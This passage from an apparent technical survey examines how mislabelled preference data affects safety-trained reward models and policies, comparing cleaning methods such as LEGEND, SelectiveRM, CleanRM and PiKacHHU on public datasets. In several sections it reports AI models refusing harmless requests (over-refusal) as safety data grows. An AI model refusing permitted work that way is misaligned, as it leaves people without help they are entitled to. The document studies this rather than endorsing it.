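The ordinary reward model scored higher than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but the corrected ones did better on labels from GPT-4. A developer who looked only at the original labels would therefore have rejected the corrections.

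The method's main weakness is that the models used to check the labels were trained on those same labels. In the earlier example about doses of medicine, where 70 of the 100 medicine labels were wrong, the reward model rates the 30 correct ones as doubtful and the 70 wrong ones as reliable. It also correctly rates the 45 wrong labels on other subjects as doubtful.

| | Wrong labels, medicine | Wrong labels, other pairs | Wrong labels, all pairs |
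|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70% | 5% | 11.5% |
| After dropping doubted pairs | 100% | 0% | 7.6% |
| After flipping doubted labels | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |

The overall error rate falls either way, but every correct label about medicine is lost. Training ten models instead of one doesn't help, because all ten learn the same mistake.

### Safety margins from a language model's embeddings

Training ten reward models just to grade the labels also takes a lot of compute. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) estimates margins without training any. When one property of a text changes, a language model's internal representation of the text, its embedding, often shifts in a consistent direction, and *LEGEND* looks for the direction that corresponds to safety.

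They took about 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and had a version of Llama 2 with no safety training answer them. They paired each answer with a stock refusal such as "I cannot answer that". For each request, they subtracted the embedding of the harmful answer from that of the refusal. They averaged these differences and scaled the result to length 1 to get the safety direction. To grade a preference pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and measured how far the result pointed in that direction. They then sorted the pairs into ten equal groups and gave the lowest group a margin of 0.1, the next 0.2, and so on up to 1.

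The table shows the average gain in accuracy over training without margins for four reward models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. "Ensemble" is Wang and colleagues' method with one or three reward models. The times are for an ensemble of the largest reward model.

| Source of the margins | Gain on HH-RLHF, harmless | Gain on Safe-RLHF | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of one | 0.81 points | 1.52 points | About 1.5 hours |
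| Ensemble of three | 1.89 points | 2.62 points | Over 4 hours |
| LEGEND | 2.05 points | 2.34 points | 21–23 minutes |

The gains over training without margins are statistically significant, but the differences between LEGEND and the ensemble of three aren't, so LEGEND's advantage over the ensemble is speed. The training sets were small, with about 12,000 and 9,000 pairs, and individual gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points.

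LEGEND doesn't correct labels. If a worker clicked on the wrong response, the difference between the embeddings should point away from safety, which would help a developer spot the error. But the grouping step turns even the most negative value into a margin of +0.1, so the method pushes the reward model towards the wrong response slightly harder than if there were no margin. An easy extension would be to keep the sign and soften or check the labels with clearly negative values.

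The safety direction may also partly be a refusal direction, since every safe example used to derive it is a stock refusal. When Feng and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of many responses to 100 questions, GPT-4 preferred the LEGEND picks more often when there were 128 or 256 responses to choose from. With 32 or 64, LEGEND sometimes did worse. The researchers read those cases and found that it had picked harmless responses unrelated to the question.

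A larger annotator model doesn't guarantee better margins either. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 provided the margins instead of the 7-billion-parameter version, the two smallest reward models did worse than with no margins.

### SelectiveRM: leaving out labels that don't fit

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, introduces SelectiveRM, a method that filters labels during training and updates which ones it ignores at every step. It uses single responses labeled high or low rather than preference pairs.

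Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Here the suppliers are the labelled responses and the customers are the network's current predictions. The cost of matching labelled response i with the prediction for response j is

cost = (distance between the two texts' embeddings)² + loss between label i and prediction j

A match has a low penalty if the texts are similar and the label is close to the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match all the data, so a wrong label gets a high penalty, which training then reduces by fitting the label. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data and leaves out the part with the highest penalties, so the network learns only from the matched labels.

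For example, suppose four nearly identical answers about picking locks have three labels of 1 and one label of 0, and the network predicts 0.8 for all of them. The squared error is 0.04 for each label of 1 and 0.64 for the label of 0. If κ is 0.75, SelectiveRM leaves out the 0 and the prediction moves towards 1, whereas ordinary training would settle at 0.75. Leaving out the 0 is useful if it was a mistake, but if one careful annotator in four disagrees, it removes a legitimate opinion and makes the network too confident.

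The researchers simulated the noise by flipping labels in the training data and tested on unflipped ones. They treated the severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as correct because they had estimated that very few were wrong. On this dataset, the mean squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057 with their method, and R², the share of label variation the predictions explain, rose from 0.642 to 0.772. The best of 15 rival methods reached 0.062 and 0.752. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. The error was 0.062 with that step but no text similarity in the cost function, and 0.072 with text similarity but every label matched.

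The gains in policy training were smaller. The team used each reward model to train two policies and had another language model judge their responses on three safety tests. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT and from 0.658 to 0.684 on DAN. Llama2-7B, which was already quite safe, gained between 1 and 4 points.

Using SelectiveRM on real data requires a guess at the error rate, because the best κ in these experiments was roughly one minus the share of flipped labels. The researchers knew that share because they had flipped the labels themselves. Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF run from about 5% to 39%, so a reasonable κ could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.95. The researchers also concede that the method may fail when the errors form a consistent pattern. In the medicine example, the 30 correct labels would be the ones that don't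 fit their neighbours.

### CleanRM: calibrating on a few clean labels

Escaping that trap requires information from outside the crowd. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can get trustworthy labels for about 5% of the data, for instance from experts, and uses them to estimate how unreliable each of the other labels is. Like SelectiveRM, which Pan also led, it scores single responses.

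CleanRM gives each response two error rates. μ is the chance that a response whose true label is 1 was recorded as 0, and ν is the chance of the opposite mistake. A small network predicts both from the text. Given these rates, the method reconstructs the true label from the recorded label r as

estimated true label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.14 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.29. Neither is a possible label, but on average they equal the true label. Responses whose true label is 1 get 1.14 in 90% of cases and −0.29 in the other 10%, which averages to 1. For responses whose true label is 0, the average is 0.

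Nobody knows the rates in advance, so the small network has to learn them. It adjusts μ and ν until the reconstructed labels, together with their texts, match the clean ones as closely as possible. Optimal transport measures the mismatch, with the same kind of cost function as in SelectiveRM. If polite answers about doses are often labelled dangerous in the clean sample but fine by the crowd, the network can reduce the mismatch most easily by raising the error rate for such answers.

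The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For a recorded 1, it is

corrected loss = [(1 − ν) × loss if the label is 1 − μ × loss if the label is 0] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for a recorded 0 the two labels and the two rates swap places. With the rates above, a recorded 1 counts 1.14 times as a 1 and −0.14 times as a 0. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels on average, provided that the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1. The correction becomes fragile near that limit. At μ = ν = 0.4, each label counts three times in one direction and minus twice in the other, so small errors in the rates matter a great deal.

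The noise was again simulated, this time with flip rates that varied by response according to another reward model's scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, CleanRM raised R² from 0.652 with ordinary training to 0.803 and cut the mean squared error from 0.086 to 0.049. SelectiveRM, which used no clean labels, reached 0.769 and 0.057. TrainRef, the strongest rival that used clean labels, was within 0.002 of SelectiveRM on both measures. Several other methods that used clean labels did worse than SelectiveRM, so having a clean sample does not guarantee better results. However, CleanRM's mean absolute error of 0.105 was higher than that of five rivals.

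Most of the gain depends on letting the error rates vary between responses. Using one rate for all responses gave an R² of only 0.689 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

They trained policies with these reward models too. The table gives safety scores, where higher is safer.

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B | SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 |
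| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Ordinary | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SelectiveRM | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| Llama3.1-8B | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

These improvements are large, and much larger than those reported in SelectiveRM's own paper. The two papers use different policies and different simulated noise, so it's hard to say which figures a developer should expect. The tests also mostly reward caution. A policy that refused every request would do well on HarmBench and DAN, and neither paper reports how often its policies refused harmless requests.

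The clean sample is affordable. For the harmless part of HH-RLHF, 5% is 2,100 pairs, and three careful labels for each would cost about $4,200 at the higher of the two rates used earlier. On UltraFeedback, a general dataset, the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the clean sample, or 3% of the data. However, CleanRM can't yet use clean preference pairs, and Pan and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Five per cent may also be too little for rare subjects, because the 100 medicine pairs would contribute only about five clean ones from which to learn an error rate.

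### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The tests of SelectiveRM and CleanRM used noise that the researchers added. *Clean First, Align Later* instead tests 13 data-cleaning methods on four datasets as published, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench (2025). For each method, the researchers cleaned the data, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses, trained it further with DPO and compared the result with a policy trained on the original data.

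Some methods find doubtful pairs by having GPT-4o score both responses, or by using eight reward models trained on the dataset to measure the gap between the two responses, much as Wang and colleagues did. Others use a majority or unanimous vote of six public reward models. Two methods ignore the labels and keep only about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety. The rest measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the chosen response, either alone or compared with the rejected one. Five of the methods have two versions, one that removes the doubtful pairs and one that flips their labels.

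The table shows the average score that a separate general-purpose reward model gave the policies' responses on the two datasets with harmlessness labels. Policies trained on the original data averaged 6.00 on HH-RLHF and 6.32 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| How the method finds doubtful pairs | HH-RLHF, remove | HH-RLHF, flip | PKU-SafeRLHF, remove | PKU-SafeRLHF, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's scores | 6.11 | 5.77 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
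| Gap in eight reward models | 6.33 | 5.25 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| All six public reward models | 6.28 | 6.84 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Majority of the six | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| Simple prompts | 6.72 | – | 7.03 | – |
| Repetitive prompts | 6.77 | – | 7.17 | – |
| Predictability of the chosen response | 3.97 | – | 6.24 | – |
| Gap in predictability | 5.82 | 5.33 | 7.11 | 5.23 |

Removing pairs whose labels a majority of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest average score on all four datasets. On two of them, training on the remaining pairs also beat training on the original data with all five language models and in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. Removing the pairs improved results even for a version of DPO designed to tolerate noisy labels.

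An outside committee has an advantage over models trained on the dataset because it hasn't learned the mistakes of that dataset's workers. But the judge is also a public reward model, and reward models tend to favour similar responses. GPT-4o's comparisons are a partial check, and they rank different methods first. Keeping complex prompts came first on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, although that method doesn't use the labels. At least part of the benefit of "cleaning" must therefore come from better prompts rather than fewer wrong labels.

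The paper reports GPT-4o's comparisons as the combined share of wins and ties, which makes them easy to misread. If two policies are equally good and tie on 30% of prompts, each scores 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored above 50% by this measure, while the reward model rated ten of them below the original data.

The unanimous rule removes a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes, since a majority also rejects any pair that all six reward models reject. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the smaller set halved the score, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Unstable training seems the most likely explanation for this odd result, and differences of a few tenths between methods probably mean little.

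### Removing or flipping?

Removing doubtful pairs gave a higher average score than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. The comparison using GPT-4o's scores is the most useful for deciding whether to relabel, because flipping the labels GPT-4o disagrees with amounts to relabelling by a language model. Flipping those labels lowered the score on all four datasets, while removing the same pairs raised it on three.

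Removing flagged pairs is the best choice only if their labels are about as likely to be wrong as right, or if the pairs are bad in some other way. If every flagged pair had a right answer, flipping the labels should work better than removing the pairs when more than half the labels were wrong, and leaving them unchanged should work better when fewer than half were wrong.

The researchers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Relabelling can't fix those pairs. Removal also suits the training method, because the policy first imitates the chosen responses, and flipping a pair of two harmful responses only gives it a different harmful response to imitate. Reward model training doesn't have that step, so flipping may do better there, as it did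 for Wang and colleagues and for the Skywork team.

The paper's explanation for why the committee beat GPT-4o is less convincing. According to the paper, a single judge forced to choose between two harmful responses keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But the majority rule removes a pair only if at least four of six models vote against it. If each model voted at random with even odds, the committee would remove only 34% of these pairs, so it would keep more of them than GPT-4o does.

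How much to remove is also uncertain. The paper recommends 20 to 30%, in line with the noise that Wang and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. But the method based on eight reward models showed no clear peak on HH-RLHF, scoring 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06 after removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, all four cuts lowered the score, and larger cuts lowered it more.

The researchers acknowledge that none of the four datasets has ground-truth labels. They can measure whether a policy improved, but not how many wrong labels a method caught or how many correct ones it discarded, so a method could rank first even if it discarded every correct label about medicine. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels, and the relabelled HH-RLHF test pairs proposed earlier could serve as one.

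## How the size and cleanliness of the data change the safety of the trained model

Cleaning a dataset usually leaves fewer pairs to learn from, because developers drop the doubtful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many noisy labels it takes to replace a clean one, which is simple to calculate when the errors are random.

### How many noisy labels one clean label replaces

Suppose careful annotators prefer a refusal with probability q, and each label flips at random with probability p. As shown earlier, the refusal's lead in the recorded labels is then

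q′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

The flips shrink the lead by a factor of 1 − 2p, but they don't shrink the chance variation in the labels. With n labels, the recorded share of wins typically misses q′ by √(q′(1 − q′)/n). For a near-tie this is about 1/(2√n), with or without flips, so

lead / chance error = 2(1 − 2p)(q − ½)√n

For n noisy labels to be as informative as m clean ones, (1 − 2p)√n has to equal √m, which gives

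n = m / (1 − 2p)²

For example, if 55% of careful annotators prefer the refusal, 100 clean labels show an expected margin of 5 points above 50%, with a typical error of 5 points. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the margin falls to 2 points, and it takes 625 labels to reduce the typical error to 2 points, so one clean label is worth 6.25 noisy ones.

| Flip rate | Share of the lead that survives | Noisy labels per clean one, near-tie | Noisy labels per clean one, 90% agreement |
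|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 68 |

The last column gives the number of labels needed to learn the strength of the preference equally well for pairs on which 90% of careful annotators agree. Clean labels on these pairs vary little, so flipped labels add variation as well as shrinking the preferred response's lead. The formula for near-ties therefore gives a lower limit on the number of labels needed.

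Theoretical work on DPO leads to the same rate. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant version of DPO, proves that random flips shrink the preferences that ordinary DPO learns by the same factor of 1 − 2p. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for a known flip rate ε. They prove that the resulting policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of the order of

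(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep this limit constant as the noise rises, n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The result is an upper limit for a simplified kind of policy, not a measurement, and in practice a developer has to guess the flip rate or tune it.

The formula can also compare two noisy sources. If crowdworkers mislabel 25% of pairs and careful annotators mislabel 10%, a careful label is worth (0.8/0.5)², or about 2.6 crowd labels, so it is worth buying at up to 2.6 times the price. At a 25% error rate, the 42,000 labels in the harmless part of HH-RLHF are worth about 10,500 clean ones. But published estimates of the error rate range from about 5% to 39%, so the 42,000 labels could be worth as many as 34,000 clean ones or as few as 2,000.

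### Errors that more data can't fix

The exchange rate assumes random flips. Squaring 1 − 2p removes its sign, so a flip rate of 70% gives the same 6.25 as a flip rate of 30%, even though most of the labels are then wrong. In the earlier medicine-dose example, workers chose the polite but dangerous reply in 70 of 100 pairs. With five such labels, the majority has an 84% chance of being wrong, and with 100 it is almost certain to be wrong. Collecting more labels from the same workers therefore only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

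The average error rate in that example was 11.5%, and at that rate the formula gives about 1.7 noisy labels for each clean one. A developer who followed it and collected 70% more data from the same crowd would still have a reward model that prefers dangerous doses. It would be enough to add 41 correct labels on medicine pairs or to correct 21 of the 70 wrong ones, since either change would put the correct labels in the majority.

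The formula also treats all labels as answers to the same question. But a noisy label on a subject the dataset doesn't yet cover may improve a reward model more than a clean label on the thousandth pair about shoplifting. A larger dataset may therefore help by covering more subjects, apart from any benefit of averaging out errors, so real datasets are harder to compare than the table makes them appear.

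### What more preference pairs add

Shen and colleagues, who ran the first of the flipping experiments described earlier, also trained reward models on samples of different sizes from the same four datasets. Each doubling of the PKU-SafeRLHF sample raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the model. This was the highest average gain of the four datasets. On every dataset, the larger models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones.

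Older results differ widely on how much additional data helps. Shen and colleagues cite a 2020 study of summaries in which each doubling of the data, up to 65,000 examples, added 1.1%. They also cite the 2023 report on Meta's Llama 2, whose reward models were still improving at 2.9 million examples.

Reward models needed at least half of the PKU-SafeRLHF training data to pass 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues conclude that the PKU pairs repeat one another less. The gap is smaller in absolute numbers, since half of the PKU release is about 15,000 pairs and 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF is roughly 14,000 to 40,000. But Shen and colleagues point out that accuracy levelled off sooner on LMSYS than on PKU-SafeRLHF, although the two datasets are about the same size.

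On RewardBench, whose prompts come from outside the training datasets, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues don't say which part of the benchmark they used for this comparison, but the context suggests the safety section.

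Random label noise alone is unlikely to explain this result. For 140,000 noisy labels to be only as useful as 10,000 clean ones, about 37% of them would have to be flipped, even if every PKU label were correct. The difference in what the labels measure explains more. Only about 37,000 of the 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs would have harmlessness labels, and the helpfulness labels on the rest can conflict with them. The rule-based relabelling experiment had the same weakness.

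HH-RLHF also has many more pairs in which the two responses are nearly alike. Shen and colleagues measured this similarity with text embeddings and trained reward models only on pairs whose responses differed clearly. With the number of pairs held constant, this often helped the smallest model (350 million parameters) but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Similar responses are therefore probably not the main reason HH-RLHF did so badly.

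### A few hundred safety examples

Reward model accuracy doesn't show how a policy will behave. The clearest evidence on how data size affects behaviour comes from a simpler kind of training, in which the policy imitates good answers and sees no rejected ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added safety examples to the data used to teach Meta's early LLaMA models to follow instructions. A few hundred examples, 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard tests of ability. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests.

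Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar result with the same safety dataset. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. In the table, the harm score comes from a reward model that grades answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The other two columns show how often the trained model gave an unsafe answer to an attack prompt, according to a separate classifier. "Selected" examples all contain a refusal of a harmful request and are spread evenly over the categories of harm.

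| Safety examples added | Harm score, random examples | Unsafe answers, random examples | Unsafe answers, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Nearly all of the safety improvement came from the first 350 examples. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 lowered the rate of unsafe answers by less than two percentage points, while over-refusal kept rising as the dataset grew. Selecting examples rather than choosing them at random helped most when there were few of them. At 150 examples, selection improved safety as much as adding about 50 more random examples, but from 350 upwards the differences between selected and random examples were within the margins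 of error.

(The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. This seems to be a slip for 0.5%, since the matching result in the paper used 100 examples on top of 20,000.)

Some of the over-refusal may come from bad examples. The safety dataset includes a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the answer the model is trained to imitate begins with "No" and warns that robbery is illegal. Pham and colleagues class this as a needless refusal. But over-refusal also rose in the runs that used only refusals of harmful requests, so removing bad examples would not fully solve the problem. Even correct examples can teach too much caution if nearly all of them are refusals.

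Pham and colleagues also repaired bad data by having GPT-4o mini rewrite the unsafe answers to about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails requests as refusals, which cost about $0.70. At every sample size, a policy trained on these refusals gave fewer unsafe answers than one trained on a random sample of the answers BeaverTails already labels as safe. The repair cost far less than relabelling would. But it replaced the responses, as OpenAI did when it repaired its own safety data, so the experiment did not test the effect of correcting labels.

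### Policies trained on cleaned HH-RLHF

Liu and colleagues directly tested the effect of cleaner labels. They used GPT-4 to clean HH-RLHF and called the result CHH-RLHF. They then trained two small models with DPO, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data, with the same settings. A reward model, Starling-34B, scored the trained models' responses, with higher (less negative) scores being better.

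| Policy | Training data | Harmless prompts | Helpful prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Original | −10.3 | −10.0 | −10.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Cleaned | −9.5 | −9.7 | −9.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Original | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Cleaned | −8.9 | −9.0 | −9.0 |

Cleaning raised all six scores, by 0.8 on harmless prompts and by 0.3 to 0.7 on the others. The scores come from another model, Starling-34B, and nobody counted how often these policies gave harmful answers, so the results don't show whether cleaning made such answers less frequent. Starling-34B agrees with GPT-4's labels more often than the crowdworkers did, so it would probably give a higher score to a policy trained on those labels whether or not they were right about harm.

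The gain on harmless prompts is also odd because the cleaned training set seems to contain hardly any harmlessness pairs, as the counts discussed earlier suggest. The policies must therefore have improved on harmful prompts after training on corrected helpfulness labels. That could happen if GPT-4, which had to weigh harmlessness equally, reversed labels that favoured an eager but harmful answer. Alternatively, the policies trained on the cleaned data may write better prose, and Starling-34B may score it higher. Most of the cleaning reversed labels rather than removing pairs, but the team didn't test the two separately.

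Liu and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B by reinforcement learning with each of four reward models. People and GPT-4 compared the resulting models' responses with the chosen responses in the mixed test set. The last two columns show the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Reward model | Starling-34B's score, harmless prompts | People's verdict, mixed prompts | GPT-4's verdict, mixed prompts |
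|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −8.9 | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 |
| Ziya-7B | −8.3 | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −7.9 | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| Starling-7B | −7.1 | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 |

The policies rank in the same order as their reward models do by accuracy on the cleaned harmless test set. This supports the view that a more accurate reward model gives a better policy, and the human verdicts make it less likely that the ranking only reflects one model's scoring. But the human verdicts are weak evidence about safety, because the mixed test set appears to consist almost entirely of helpfulness prompts. On harmless prompts, the only evidence is again Starling-34B's score, which may favor the winning policy because that policy learned from a smaller Starling model. The four reward models also differ in much more than how clean their data is.

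Reward scores during training were misleading. The policy trained with Beaver-7B received the highest average reward but turned out worst, while the one trained with Starling-7B received the lowest and turned out best. Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models caused this. A simpler explanation is that scores from different reward models can't be compared, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point.

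### PiKacHHU: keeping 12% of the pairs

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses much stricter cleaning and newer policies. The researchers started with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as safe or unsafe, and kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The remaining 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs form a dataset called PiKacHHU.

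The paper describes the filter as a remedy for inconsistent labels and the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but its counts don't support this. It gives the shares of unsafe chosen responses, safe rejected responses and pairs kept, which are enough to work out the share of each of the four combinations of safe and unsafe responses in a pair.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
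|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains inverted labels, and it has about 1,000 pairs, or 1.1%. Nearly everything the filter removed from PKU-SafeRLHF was a pair of harmful responses, and the labels may well be correct about which one is less harmful. Most of what it removed from HH-RLHF was pairs of safe responses, probably because most of the sample came from the helpful part. The filter therefore changed what the data is about much more than how accurate the labels are, and the 88% that Kumar and colleagues discarded is not an error rate.

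They then trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 7,400 of the pairs. They used "abliterated" versions, from which other developers had removed the built-in safety guardrails, so the models had to learn safety from the new data. They compared standard DPO with their own method, which presents pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if, before this training, the model's own answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. The method splits the data into three stages, and after each stage the current model becomes the new reference model.

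The table shows the average share of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful on three public sets of harmful prompts. It also shows the rate of over-refusal on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Policy | Harmful, no safety training | Harmful, standard DPO | Harmful, easy-to-hard DPO | Over-refusal, standard DPO | Over-refusal, easy-to-hard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
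| LLaMA-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

A few thousand clean pairs were enough to remove most of the harmful behaviour, even with standard DPO. The trained models showed little over-refusal, which counts against the earlier warning about datasets in which a refusal is never the rejected response. This may be because developers had altered the starting models to comply with every request. A model that starts with some caution may react differently.

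These results also show that accuracy on preference pairs only weakly tracks behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, the easy-to-hard method ordered 88.8% of the held-out pairs correctly, only 2.7 points more than standard DPO's 86.1%, but its rate of harmful responses was almost 25 points lower.

Kumar and colleagues used the same model for filtering and judging, so they checked its verdicts. Two of them labelled 200 responses, 100 that the model had judged safe and 100 that it had judged unsafe, without seeing its verdicts. The model agreed with them on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had judged a harmful response safe. They call the published harmful rates mild underestimates, but the 13 errors were all among the 100 "safe" verdicts. If 13% of such verdicts were wrong for every policy, the average harmful rate would be about 33% for standard DPO instead of 23.5%, and about 22% for the easy-to-hard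 method instead of 9.9%. This correction may be too large for the safety-trained models, because the sample included responses from models with no safety training.

#### Less data, and dirtier data

Kumar and colleagues also trained policies on parts of PiKacHHU. The table gives the average share of harmful responses, from one training run each.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
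| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Easy-to-hard DPO, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Easy-to-hard DPO, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Easy-to-hard DPO, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

The second half of the data made LLaMA-3-8B no safer, but Qwen3-8B's safety depended on it. These results come from single runs, which are unreliable here. Qwen3-8B's figure was 4.0% in this run but averaged 13.3% over three runs in the main experiment, which used a slightly smaller training set.

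They didn't train a policy on the unfiltered 92,840 pairs, so the benefit of the filter itself is unknown. The nearest comparison is a second corpus of 45,175 pairs, four times the size of PiKacHHU. They built it from BeaverTails by matching every answer that annotators had labelled safe with every unsafe answer to the same question, up to 50 pairs per question. With standard DPO, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful responses 72.2% of the time after training on this corpus and 22.2% after training on PiKacHHU. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 58.5% and 38.1%.

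Kumar and colleagues take the low accuracy on held-out BeaverTails pairs, 61 to 63% instead of almost 90%, as a sign that the labels are noisier. Noise can't explain the whole gap. If 10% of the safe-or-unsafe labels are wrong, about 81% of such pairs still have the right order, 18% compare two equally safe or equally unsafe answers, and 1% are inverted. A perfect model would then score about 90%. The pairs also come from only 4,617 questions, so the corpus may have more pairs but cover fewer subjects. One run on the unfiltered pairs and another on a random 10,931 of them would separate these effects.

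Dataset size mattered little on BeaverTails. With the easy-to-hard method, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses 24.4% of the time after training on half of the pairs, 20.8% on three-quarters and 23.2% on all.

The gains shrink for models that already have safety training. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the ordinary releases of the three models, the rate of harmful responses after standard DPO was at or below 1% on two prompt sets and between 5 and 7% on the third. The easy-to-hard method lowered the rate on the third set to between 3 and 5%. Most developers who add safety data today start from such a model, so they should expect improvements of this size rather than the much larger ones seen in the abliterated versions.

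### Refusals that depend on who the question is about

An average rate of over-refusal can hide large differences between prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 large, Pythia-2.8B and OPT-2.7B on HH-RLHF. They chose these older models because none had undergone extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part alone, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then sampled 25 responses to each XSTest prompt and counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry".

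| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
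| OPT-2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

Adding the harmlessness data took the models from almost never refusing unsafe prompts to refusing about half of them, but they also refused up to a third of safe prompts. These figures probably overstate how much safety the models learned, because the phrase search can also count an answer like "I'm so sorry I don't understand" as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the full GPT-2 model's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on helpfulness.

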